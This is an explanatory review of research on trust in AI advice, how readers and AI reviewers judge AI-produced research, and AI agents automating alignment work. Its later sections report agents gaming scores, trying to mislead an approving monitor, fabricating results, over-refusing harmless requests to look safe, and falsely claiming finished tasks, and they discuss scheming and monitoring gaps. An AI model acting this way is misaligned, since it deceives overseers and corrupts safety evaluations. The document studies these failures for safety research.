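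When people saw advice from only one source, they gave it a weight of 0.65 if it came from enterprise AI and 0.55 if it came from personal AI or the human expert. These estimates are imprecise, and the ranking depends on the method. When Liu and Sinchaisri instead calculated the weight on advice (WOA) for each round and averaged it across people, the human expert ranked highest at 0.44, followed by personal AI at 0.41 and enterprise AI at 0.38.

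The two methods differ because the first gives more influence to rounds where the advice is far from the person's own forecast. Suppose somebody fully adopts advice that is 100 units away and ignores advice that is 10 units away. Their average WOA is 0.5, but the first method gives 100² / (100² + 10²), or 0.99. The higher figures therefore suggest that people moved a larger share of the way when the advice was far from their forecast. Neither method gives good evidence that people preferred AI to a human expert or the reverse. The sources were also paired with different forecasting tasks in a fixed order, so the tasks could explain the gaps.

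In other rounds, players had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code, but in only 19.6% with a ten-character code and eight seconds to type it, when more than half of the attempts failed. Across ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 players never obtained the advice. A measure of weight on advice leaves out people who never look at it, such as the physicians who did not consult ChatGPT.

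Liu and Sinchaisri also show mathematically how an adviser would respond to people who discount its advice. If a person starts at m and always moves a share w of the way towards the advice, an adviser who wants the person to end at t should recommend

m + (t − m) / w

For example, if a researcher thinks a claim is 30% likely and always moves 0.3 of the way toward an adviser's estimate, an adviser who wants the researcher to end at 45% should say 80%. An adviser that learns about this discount therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the researcher would then be right to discount its advice. The paper does not test whether AI systems exaggerate in this way.

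### Errors that nobody points out

The 2015 finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm that errs holds only if they find out that it erred. Unlike the 2015 forecasters, the students in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues never learned the true answers, and four wrong answers in a row did not lower their confidence in the assistant.

Those students did resist some of the bad advice. On the first four questions, where they felt sure of their answers, they ended up agreeing with the assistant in 83% of disagreements if it was always right and in 53% if it was always wrong. But this did not make them more cautious on the fifth question. When nobody says who was right, a disagreement does not have to count against the adviser. The students were no more cautious even though they had some suspicion of the always-wrong assistant, which they rated as incorrect more often than the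 always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7).

Knowledge of the subject offers some protection against a language model's false arguments. Jones and colleagues estimate from all four experiments combined that language models were about 17 points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood if the person was 90% confident beforehand, but only about 1 point more persuasive if the person was 50% confident. Most of the difference came from people who were both confident and right, though even they gave in to the false argument about 60% of the time at 90% confidence. People who were confident but wrong resisted the truth only slightly more than people who were unsure. The participants were students and online workers, so experts may well resist falsehoods better on questions in their own field.

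When nobody provides the true answers, people judge an adviser by the errors they notice. If an adviser is wrong a share e of the time and the user notices a share f of the errors, the user sees an error rate of e × f. An adviser that is wrong 10% of the time but makes mistakes that are easy to spot (f = 0.8) appears to be wrong 8% of the time, while one that is wrong 30% of the time but whose mistakes are hidden in plausible arguments (f = 0.1) appears to be wrong 3% of the time. A researcher who reacts to errors as the 2015 participants did would lose confidence in the more accurate adviser first.

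## Readers and authors judging research that AI produced

Readers of a research write-up rarely know the true answer, like the students whom Jones and colleagues never told which answers were correct, but they may know who or what wrote it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested how this knowledge affects machine learning experts when they read abstracts.

### Abstracts with and without a stated source

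Of the 69 readers, about 60% worked in industry and 30% in academia, and most had a doctorate. A vendor recruited 53 of them, all of whom had submitted or reviewed a machine learning paper in the past five years. The other 16 worked at the researchers' company.

Akpinar and colleagues took 150 peer-reviewed papers from before ChatGPT's release, so that people had almost certainly written the original abstracts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, then made two more versions of each abstract, one by editing the original and one by writing a new abstract from the rest of the paper.

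Each reader rated three abstracts of different kinds, each from a different paper. They scored 18 statements, such as "The abstract uses clear language", from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). About half of the readers knew how each abstract had been written, and the others had to guess. The trust scale also included statements about the quality of the abstract and of the research behind it.

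Readers correctly identified the source of 35 of 98 abstracts (36%), hardly better than the third expected from random guessing. They mistook 20 of the 33 AI-written abstracts for purely human work, but recognized only 14 of the 32 purely human ones.

| Abstract | Trust, source unknown | Trust, source stated | Clarity, source unknown | Clarity, source stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
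| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

Readers who had to guess the source of an abstract trusted the AI-written ones most on average, but the differences were small and, with about 33 ratings of each kind, could easily be due to chance. Stating the source raised trust in the human-written abstracts by 0.40 and in the edited ones by 0.55, but in the AI-written ones by only 0.03, so the AI-written abstracts became the least trusted.

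Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness about the source itself raises trust. That may be right, but the two groups were different people, and the informed group could have been more generous. In that case, the AI label must have lowered trust in the AI-written abstracts about as much as the extra generosity raised it. The paper reports no direct test of whether stating the source affected the three kinds of abstract differently.

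Readers also saw all three versions of each abstract and picked a favourite. In the informed group, 55% chose the AI-edited version, while the guessing group had no clear preference. Readers in both groups chose the abstract they had just rated in detail less often than chance would predict (22% against 33%). Close reading may reveal faults that a quick look misses. For the same reason, a researcher who checks an agent's report line by line but skims a colleague's could come to prefer the colleague's.

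Readers who did not know an abstract's source put some effort into looking for signs of AI. One blamed a human-written abstract's "unnecessarily complicated phrases" on a language model, and another praised an AI-written one as the work of "a well educated researcher". Readers who knew the source commented more on whether an abstract gave numbers to support its results.

The labels were always true, so nobody saw an AI-written abstract labeled as human-written, or the reverse. Logg and colleagues' experiments on numerical advice better isolate the effect of the label because they put both labels on the same number. All of the abstracts also described research by people, and a reader can trust an AI to summarize a human study without trusting it to run one.

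### Few experiments with peer reviewers

Hardly any experiments have practising scientists judge whole papers while varying only the stated source. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) report in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* that they know of no study that tests whether a statement about AI use by itself changes a human reviewer's rating.

The nearest evidence concerns AI-written text, and it is mixed. In a study of scientific abstracts, people's decisions to accept did not depend on whether AI had generated the text. In real peer review, human reviewers gave weak papers lower ratings when a detector found AI-written text in them, but this was not true of strong papers. The peer review result isn't from an experiment, so the lower ratings may reflect other carelessness by authors who paste in AI text.

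Readers may care more about who did the thinking than who did the writing. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer science researchers when authors should disclose their use of AI. The researchers considered disclosure most necessary when AI had helped design the research and when people had contributed little. An AI research agent meets both conditions, so scientists may react more strongly to its work than the readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study did to abstracts.

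### Two studies judged by the people who asked the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had experts judge entire studies. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. An AI agent worked on each question without access to the paper, and an author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation.

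One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's persona by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data, without having the correct answers for that data. Neither question has an automatic way to score answers.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to copies of itself. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. It handled the engineering with almost no human help, but neither paper came close to acceptance.

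David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a reject. He objected that the agent had picked its five main traits by hand and that the results did not hold up when the agent expanded the set to ten. The agent also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which could make the agent's control over the model look better than it was. Africa saw little practical use for the method, since the agent's own results showed no advantage over an existing one.

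Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the detector paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". He also thought the agent's alternative detector largely repeated published work. The agent had compared this detector with its own re-implementation of an earlier method, although the original code was public.

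### Aversion, sound judgment or attachment

Both reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, and both were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to the point of runaway superintelligence. These facts give readers reason to question the verdicts.

Still, the reviewers' main complaints are specific, and many also appeared in the agents' own quality checks. Each agent could send its paper to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a review form. This internal reviewer also objected to the "hand-picked" traits and to the conclusion drawn from a handful of failed signals, and it did not accept either paper in any round of revision. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to reject them without review.

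Both reviewers found merit in the papers. Africa scored the persona paper 3 out of 4 for originality, and Nguyen praised the other paper's candour about its limitations. Both were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. These concessions suggest that the reviewers didn't dislike the papers only because an AI had written them.

The authors showed some signs of attachment to their own approach. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". But the agent had never seen that paper, and a different answer to the same question may be a good one. Nguyen, however, agreed with the agent's experimental result, since in his experience the signals it tried do not work, but he objected to how far the agent had generalized from them.

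The rejections therefore look sound, but the scores are less certain. The internal AI reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject", which is milder than either human verdict. The gap could come from the authors' deeper knowledge, the AI reviewer's leniency or aversion to AI work. The human reviewers had no equally good human paper for comparison, so it is impossible to tell from their scores whether aversion affected them.

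The verdicts are also about particular models. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw many of the same failures. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

### What a blind comparison would add

A blind comparison could separate the three explanations. Researchers could give a human team the same question, time and budget as the agent, and then show reviewers both papers under either label. Let R(text, label) be the average rating of a paper by its true and stated source. Then

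label effect = R(AI, "AI") − R(AI, "human")

quality gap = R(AI, no label) − R(human, no label)

A negative label effect would be evidence of aversion, and a negative quality gap would mean that the agent's paper was worse. To detect the original authors' attachment to their own approach, researchers would compare their ratings with those of other experts in the same field. If the original authors were harsher than those experts on every paper that took a different approach from theirs, whether a person or an AI wrote it, aversion to AI would be the wrong explanation.

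Such an experiment would need about 90 reviewers per label to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, assuming that the AI label lowers ratings by half a point on the six-point scale and that reviewers' ratings of the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.2. Few research questions have that many experts, so the experiment would have to spread the reviewers over several papers.

Hiding the source may also be harder with a full paper than with an abstract, because an experienced reviewer might guess it from the style. Kirgis and colleagues had to ask the agents to rewrite their first submissions because the writing was inscrutable, and Africa still found the prose "dense and heavily hedged".

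Ordinary blind peer review would not be a good substitute. Kirgis and colleagues point out that reviewers often lack expertise in the exact question and have only a few hours for each review. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees in 2021, the results implied that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The better experiment would keep expert reviewers and hide only who did the work.

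### AI reviewers and statements about AI use

A research team with more AI-written analyses than its senior members can read may use another AI system to screen them. The shadow evaluations don't show how well this would work. The internal reviewer rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, and it might have rejected good ones too.

Leysen and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer's rating of a paper depends on what the paper says about its use of AI. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, another major machine learning conference, which requires a section on how the authors used AI, and replaced only that section. The new versions said that the authors had used no AI, that AI had helped with writing, code or research, that an agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step, or that AI had done everything.

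Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews. One was Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. The other five were language models that gave a rating either directly or after writing a review. Ratings ran from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The table shows how much the average rating changed compared with a statement of no AI use.

| Reviewer | Agent did the research, rating only | Agent did the research, review first | AI did everything, rating only | AI did everything, review first |
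|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | not tested | −2.42 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Every reviewer gave significantly lower ratings when the statement attributed all the work to AI. Only Jev, Sonnet and Argon reliably did so when it mentioned the agent, and none did when it mentioned help with writing, code or research. The penalty was usually smaller when reviewers wrote a review before rating, and it shrank most for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A team that asks its filter for only a score may therefore get one that depends more on the label than if it had asked for a review first.

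Leysen and colleagues regard the penalty as a bias because the reviewers marked the papers down without checking any code or data. But a reader who can't check the code or data might reasonably use the statement as evidence about them. In the shadow evaluations, subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, although the main agent caught each case. Unlike the other statements about AI use, the statement that AI did everything did not mention that the authors took responsibility for the content, and some of the penalty may be a reaction to that.

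Small penalties can change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers according to one AI reviewer. They changed one accepted paper at a time to disclose that an AI agent had done the research. Reviewers with a significant penalty rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers after this change than when they reviewed the papers again with the statement unchanged. But the choice of reviewer mattered even more. When the papers stated that no AI was used, Haiku gave them an average score of 3.95 and Jev gave them 8.43, and the reviewers often disagreed about which papers were better.

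Leysen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI reviewers rated papers written by language models higher than papers written by people. An AI reviewer used as a filter could then rate a paper higher for its agent-written prose but lower for disclosing that an agent wrote it, which would reward leaving the disclosure out. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could require the disclosure but hide it from the AI reviewer.

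### Language models choosing between an expert and an algorithm

AI reviewers that mark down AI-run research might have learned algorithm aversion from human writing. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested language models for this aversion in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, adapting two experiments on people. In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, most from the study by Castelo and colleagues. Every model rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. The gap was larger when the prompt called the algorithm an "LLM agent".

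The models behaved differently when they had to choose. In a version of the 2015 bet, each prompt showed ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on one of them. The expert and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half of the prompts, but the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks. They chose it about 70% of the time in the student performance task. When the prompts described two algorithms instead, the models showed no consistent preference.

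Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average gap in stated trust between the algorithm and the expert was close to zero, and the models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse. The newer models were also much better at betting on the stronger predictor. The table shows how often the models in each round did so on a typical task, as estimated from the regressions.

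| Models | Human expert was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The stated aversion to algorithms seen in the 2024 models has therefore disappeared in newer models, along with most of the preference for algorithms in betting. The small preference that remains is not statistically significant (p = .06). Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and friendlier attitudes to AI in the training data may explain the change, but they did not test either idea.

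These results do not contradict the penalties that Leysen and colleagues found. The betting prompts included a record of right and wrong predictions, but the AI reviewers had no record of the agent's earlier research. The models and tasks also differed, so neither experiment predicts how a particular filter will treat an agent's analysis. A team can test its own filter by submitting the same analysis several times with different statements about who did the work. Each review cost about 6 cents in the experiment by Leysen and colleagues.

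## Alignment studies carried out by AI agents

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents questions whose answers no program could score, and the experts rejected both papers. Agents have done much better on alignment problems that can be scored automatically. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, where 100% would match a strong model trained on correct answers, in 800 hours of combined work and for about $18,000.

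Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief), deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Two of the three researchers list Anthropic as an affiliation, and the agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

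### How the agents searched

For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, picked a training method and wrote it up. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result and posted it for the other agents.

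The score came from three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each benchmark result is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 that a method closes. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions. A method that closes 0.6 of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.6. One that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average is also 0.6. An agent therefore could not score well by improving one benchmark and ignoring another.

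For each failure, Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark from the agents, in a separate user account that only the scoring program could read. The hidden benchmark had to test the same behaviour in a different setting. For deception, the agents worked on benchmarks that pressure a model to contradict what it believes, and the hidden benchmark gave the model new incentives to deceive.

The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. From the leading methods, Chen and colleagues then chose those with the best hidden scores and tested them on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and with Petri. In Petri, one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested, and the tested model's worst behaviour is then scored. Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark, which they had used to choose the methods. The chosen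 methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and length of conversation.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When agents optimized only one prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two benchmarks the agents had not seen, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

### Write-ups frozen before the results

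Before training, each agent wrote a "mini-paper" with the motivation for the method, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system froze this text before anybody saw a result and later reposted it with the score. A second monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description. Because the text was frozen, the agent could not invent a reason for a success afterwards, and readers can see what it expected.

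An agent's write-up doesn't establish that the method worked for the stated reason. The agents' methods grew more complex over a run while scores rose, but when Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. A complex method near the top of the leaderboard may therefore not reflect growing understanding. A senior reader who finds a six-part argument convincing still doesn't know which parts the method needs.

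### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, and 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules as the agents. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the model three times.

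The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had only a day to think and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could use the results of every earlier method. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. If the agents' methods and the four human ideas were all equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best of the 150 would be expected to score about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of the four about 1.0 above it. With a standard deviation of 3 points, chance alone would give the agents a lead of about 5 points. Luck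 cannot explain the whole result, though, since the agents' methods also held up on the hidden benchmark and in Petri.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost $960, not counting the GPUs, and could test many ideas in that time. A researcher who took eight hours to come up with one untested idea would cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also ran 30 searches that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups scored similarly, so Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. They add that the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help at all, since every agent had read the same literature.

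The shared literature may explain the result. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The formula for the best weight on advice implies that an expert whose idea overlaps that much with the agents' own adds little. The agents also drifted away from the ideas they received. In an experiment on jailbreaks, teams that started from five different human ideas tried a wider range of methods than other teams at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods.

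The result therefore gives senior researchers some reason to let agents choose the method when a good score exists. It does not extend to choosing the score, which people did in this study. Chen and colleagues also concede that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

### What a senior reader has to judge

A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and one agent called this "just a lottery" in its reasoning. In ten, the agent built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plan. Some runs fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky repeat, and the paper reports none of the flagged methods.

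These are the cases the monitor found. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the transcripts in pieces, and Claude Opus 4.8, the model that ran the agents, reviewed those that looked suspicious. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of cheating this process misses. If it misses half, the true rate is about 5%. They note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might cherry-pick runs or tamper with the scoring.

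The capability checks require more judgment. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, maths or instruction-following lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could score 11 or more points lower and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them.

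Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 tries. Some of the results share a baseline because they started from the same untrained model. This makes the odds less extreme, but a small real loss is still the more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues state that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged. They write in the abstract that the methods largely preserve general capability, so a senior researcher who reads only the abstract could easily miss the pattern.

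In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version got 48.0, while the best version that passed every check got 21.6. The 48.0 version scored higher by refusing more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this trick and added a check for it in advance. That check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections, alone or with other checks. There may be other easy ways to look safe that nobody thought to check for.

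In the most ambitious test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version's Petri alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after full alignment training. The agents used only about 2,400 examples. The result covers only the ten failures that the agents were trying to fix, so it doesn't show that most of the usual alignment training is unnecessary.

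Wording could also affect how far readers generalize. The title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, includes "reliably" but not "well-characterized", the word that limits the claim to failures with good benchmarks.

### Errors that reviewers do not see

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if they never try to deceive anyone. They focus on the final judgment that a new model is safe to deploy, which they treat as an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

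Researchers cannot give an advanced model the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from the results about what the advanced model would do. Bowkis and colleagues consider this judgment a hard-to-supervise task. An agent trained on people's flawed judgments of such a task learns the same flaws, and later reviewers who share those flaws approve its work.

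They expect such errors to be harder to find in agents' research than in people's. Agents may make mistakes no person would make, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Agents also write more than people can read, and their arguments may one day be too unfamiliar for people to follow. Most importantly, training an agent to win approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

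For example, suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, 80 easy to catch and 20 hard. Reviewers catch 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, so they catch 74 and miss 26. Training then removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, leaving 8 easy errors and 18 hard ones. Reviewers now catch 9 of these 26 errors and miss 17.

The share of errors that reviewers catch has fallen from 74% to 35%, as Bowkis and colleagues predict, but the number they miss has also fallen, from 26 to 17. Training for approval increases the number of missed errors only if something else changes too. The agent might learn to present weak results more persuasively, which would make easy errors harder to catch. Or it might write twice as many papers, in which case reviewers would miss 34 errors. Readers who judge the agent by the errors they notice would also overrate the improvement,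 since noticed errors have fallen from 74 to 9 while missed errors have fallen by only a third.

### Ten analyses worth fewer than two

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that a safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because the studies may share their mistakes. Agents built on one model have the same weights and training data, and they may use the same methods. Suppose *n* analyses estimate the same quantity, each with an error of standard deviation *s*, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

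s² (r + (1 − r) / n)

If the errors are independent (r = 0), this is s²/n, and every analysis helps. If r is above 0, the first term stays however many analyses there are. Dividing s² by the whole expression gives the number of independent analyses that would be equally informative:

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

For ten analyses with r = 0.6, this is 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6.

| Correlation of errors | 10 analyses are worth | 100 analyses are worth | Upper limit |
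|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors in an agent's analyses correlate at r = 0.6, a senior researcher who already has ten of them learns almost nothing new from 90 more. One analysis by the agent and one by a person, with independent errors of the same size, are together worth two independent analyses, which is more than ten by the agent are worth. A second model helps less if it shares some of the first one's mistakes. For example, if two models write five analyses each, and the errors correlate at 0.6 within a model and 0.2 between models, the ten are worth about 2.3 independent analyses.

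Bowkis and colleagues give no value for r, so 0.6 is only an illustration. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that agents tend to think alike. Of the methods their agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used the same family of training methods. These figures describe choices of method, so they can't be converted into a correlation of errors. However, studies that use the same method share its weaknesses.

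Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance of scheming and each paper halves the odds. If the reader treats the papers as independent, the chance falls to about 0.024%. But if the reader still thinks the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong after reading the papers, and the papers provide no evidence about scheming in that case, the chance is about 2%, roughly 80 times higher. Further papers based on the same theory cannot lower it much.

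The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did not account for the overlap between their own reading and one AI prediction. A researcher with dozens of agent-written papers faces a harder version of this problem, and even a good estimate of r might not hold for long. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

### How strong the two arguments are

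Chen and colleagues have good evidence that agents can find training methods that reduce a failure when several good benchmarks for it exist. Bowkis and colleagues make a much broader claim and support it mostly by reasoning. They cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that models make serious errors on hard tasks, but because these errors were caught, they don't show that agents' hidden errors outnumber people's.

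Human researchers share mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, without evidence for it. If ten human analyses had errors correlated at 0.3, they would be worth about 2.7 independent ones, compared with 1.6 for the agents in the example. People would still have an advantage, but a much smaller one than if their ten analyses were fully independent.

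Physicists eventually corrected the mistake through experiments. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This is the most persuasive part of their case about very capable models, but it is weaker for current models, whose misbehaviour they acknowledge is often easy to catch.

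The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues as a reason for choosing to study failures that have benchmarks, thank Bowkis for feedback, and warn that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research. The open question is how much of alignment research people can turn into a score. Even in Chen and colleagues' study, people had to decide whether a benchmark captured deception and whether a better score meant a safer model. Bowkis and colleagues would count those decisions among the hardest tasks to check.

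One reply is that agents could help solve the checking problem. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) proposes using them to do a huge amount of work testing and improving how people evaluate research. The essay appeared a year before the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so it doesn't answer their specific points. The proposal is plausible for methods that researchers can test on cases with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest such tests themselves, using problems solved after the agent's training data ends, or tasks that experts can check and novices can't. But they doubt that existing methods, which break a hard question into easier ones, can combine the answers when they are correlated. Nobody has shown that a checking method validated on known cases also works on the final safety judgment, which has no known answer.

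### A record of approvals

A company might respond to these worries by requiring a person to approve every analysis. But a record of accepted and rejected work does not show whether reviewers distinguished good work from bad, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of systems that automate research.

Suppose two reviewers each read 100 analyses, of which 20 are wrong, and each rejects 10. The first rejects only wrong analyses. The second rejects at random, catching two wrong ones on average. Both have a 90% approval rate, but the first approves 10 wrong analyses and the second about 18.

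Telling a careful reviewer from a random one requires knowing which analyses are wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends adding materially incorrect proposals to the reviewers' queue and blocking them before they can do harm. In the example, the careful reviewer would catch half of the planted errors and the random one a tenth. Even a small test is informative, since with only five planted errors the careful reviewer would miss all of them about 3% of the time and the random one 59% of the time.

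Planted errors that are easier to spot than an agent's real ones would make reviewers look better than they are. Bowkis and colleagues propose a tougher version of the test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help.

Reviewers also need to see the code and logs behind a result. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. They also describe an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave feedback on a coding agent's visible output without seeing its code. The agent never completed a full task, because its bugs were in the code's logic. It made progress again when the feedback included the code. A senior researcher who reads only an agent's paper is also judging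 the work without seeing the code.

### How alignment researchers use agents' findings

None of these studies measured how far alignment researchers rely on agents' results. Chen and colleagues did not record whether anyone changed their mind after reading a mini-paper, or whether a team adopted one of the methods. Their own practice gives a small hint about reliance. They checked about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand before admitting each benchmark, but left the approval of 1,601 methods to monitoring models because people could not have rerun that many. They relied on the agents' work as far as it passed these checks.

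Two reports from other fields describe similar pressure. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says that its authors' runs produced results faster than they could review them. It adds that the builders of another system, ScientistTwo, generated 86 papers, of which human reviewers read only 33. That count shows how much people read, but not whether they believed the other 53 papers.

Most of what alignment researchers have said on the subject is opinion. Wen and colleagues think it is already practical to automate research like theirs. Bowkis and colleagues warn against trusting agents on tasks that are hard to supervise. They also mention that a company might base part of a safety assessment on a survey of its research staff, and cite one in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. Such a survey records what people say about a model, which can differ from how they use it, as the experiments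 with radiologists showed.

Findings from experiments on older tools may not apply to autonomous agents. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), nearly all of its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work on their own for long periods. Researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing suggestions also apply to autonomous actions.

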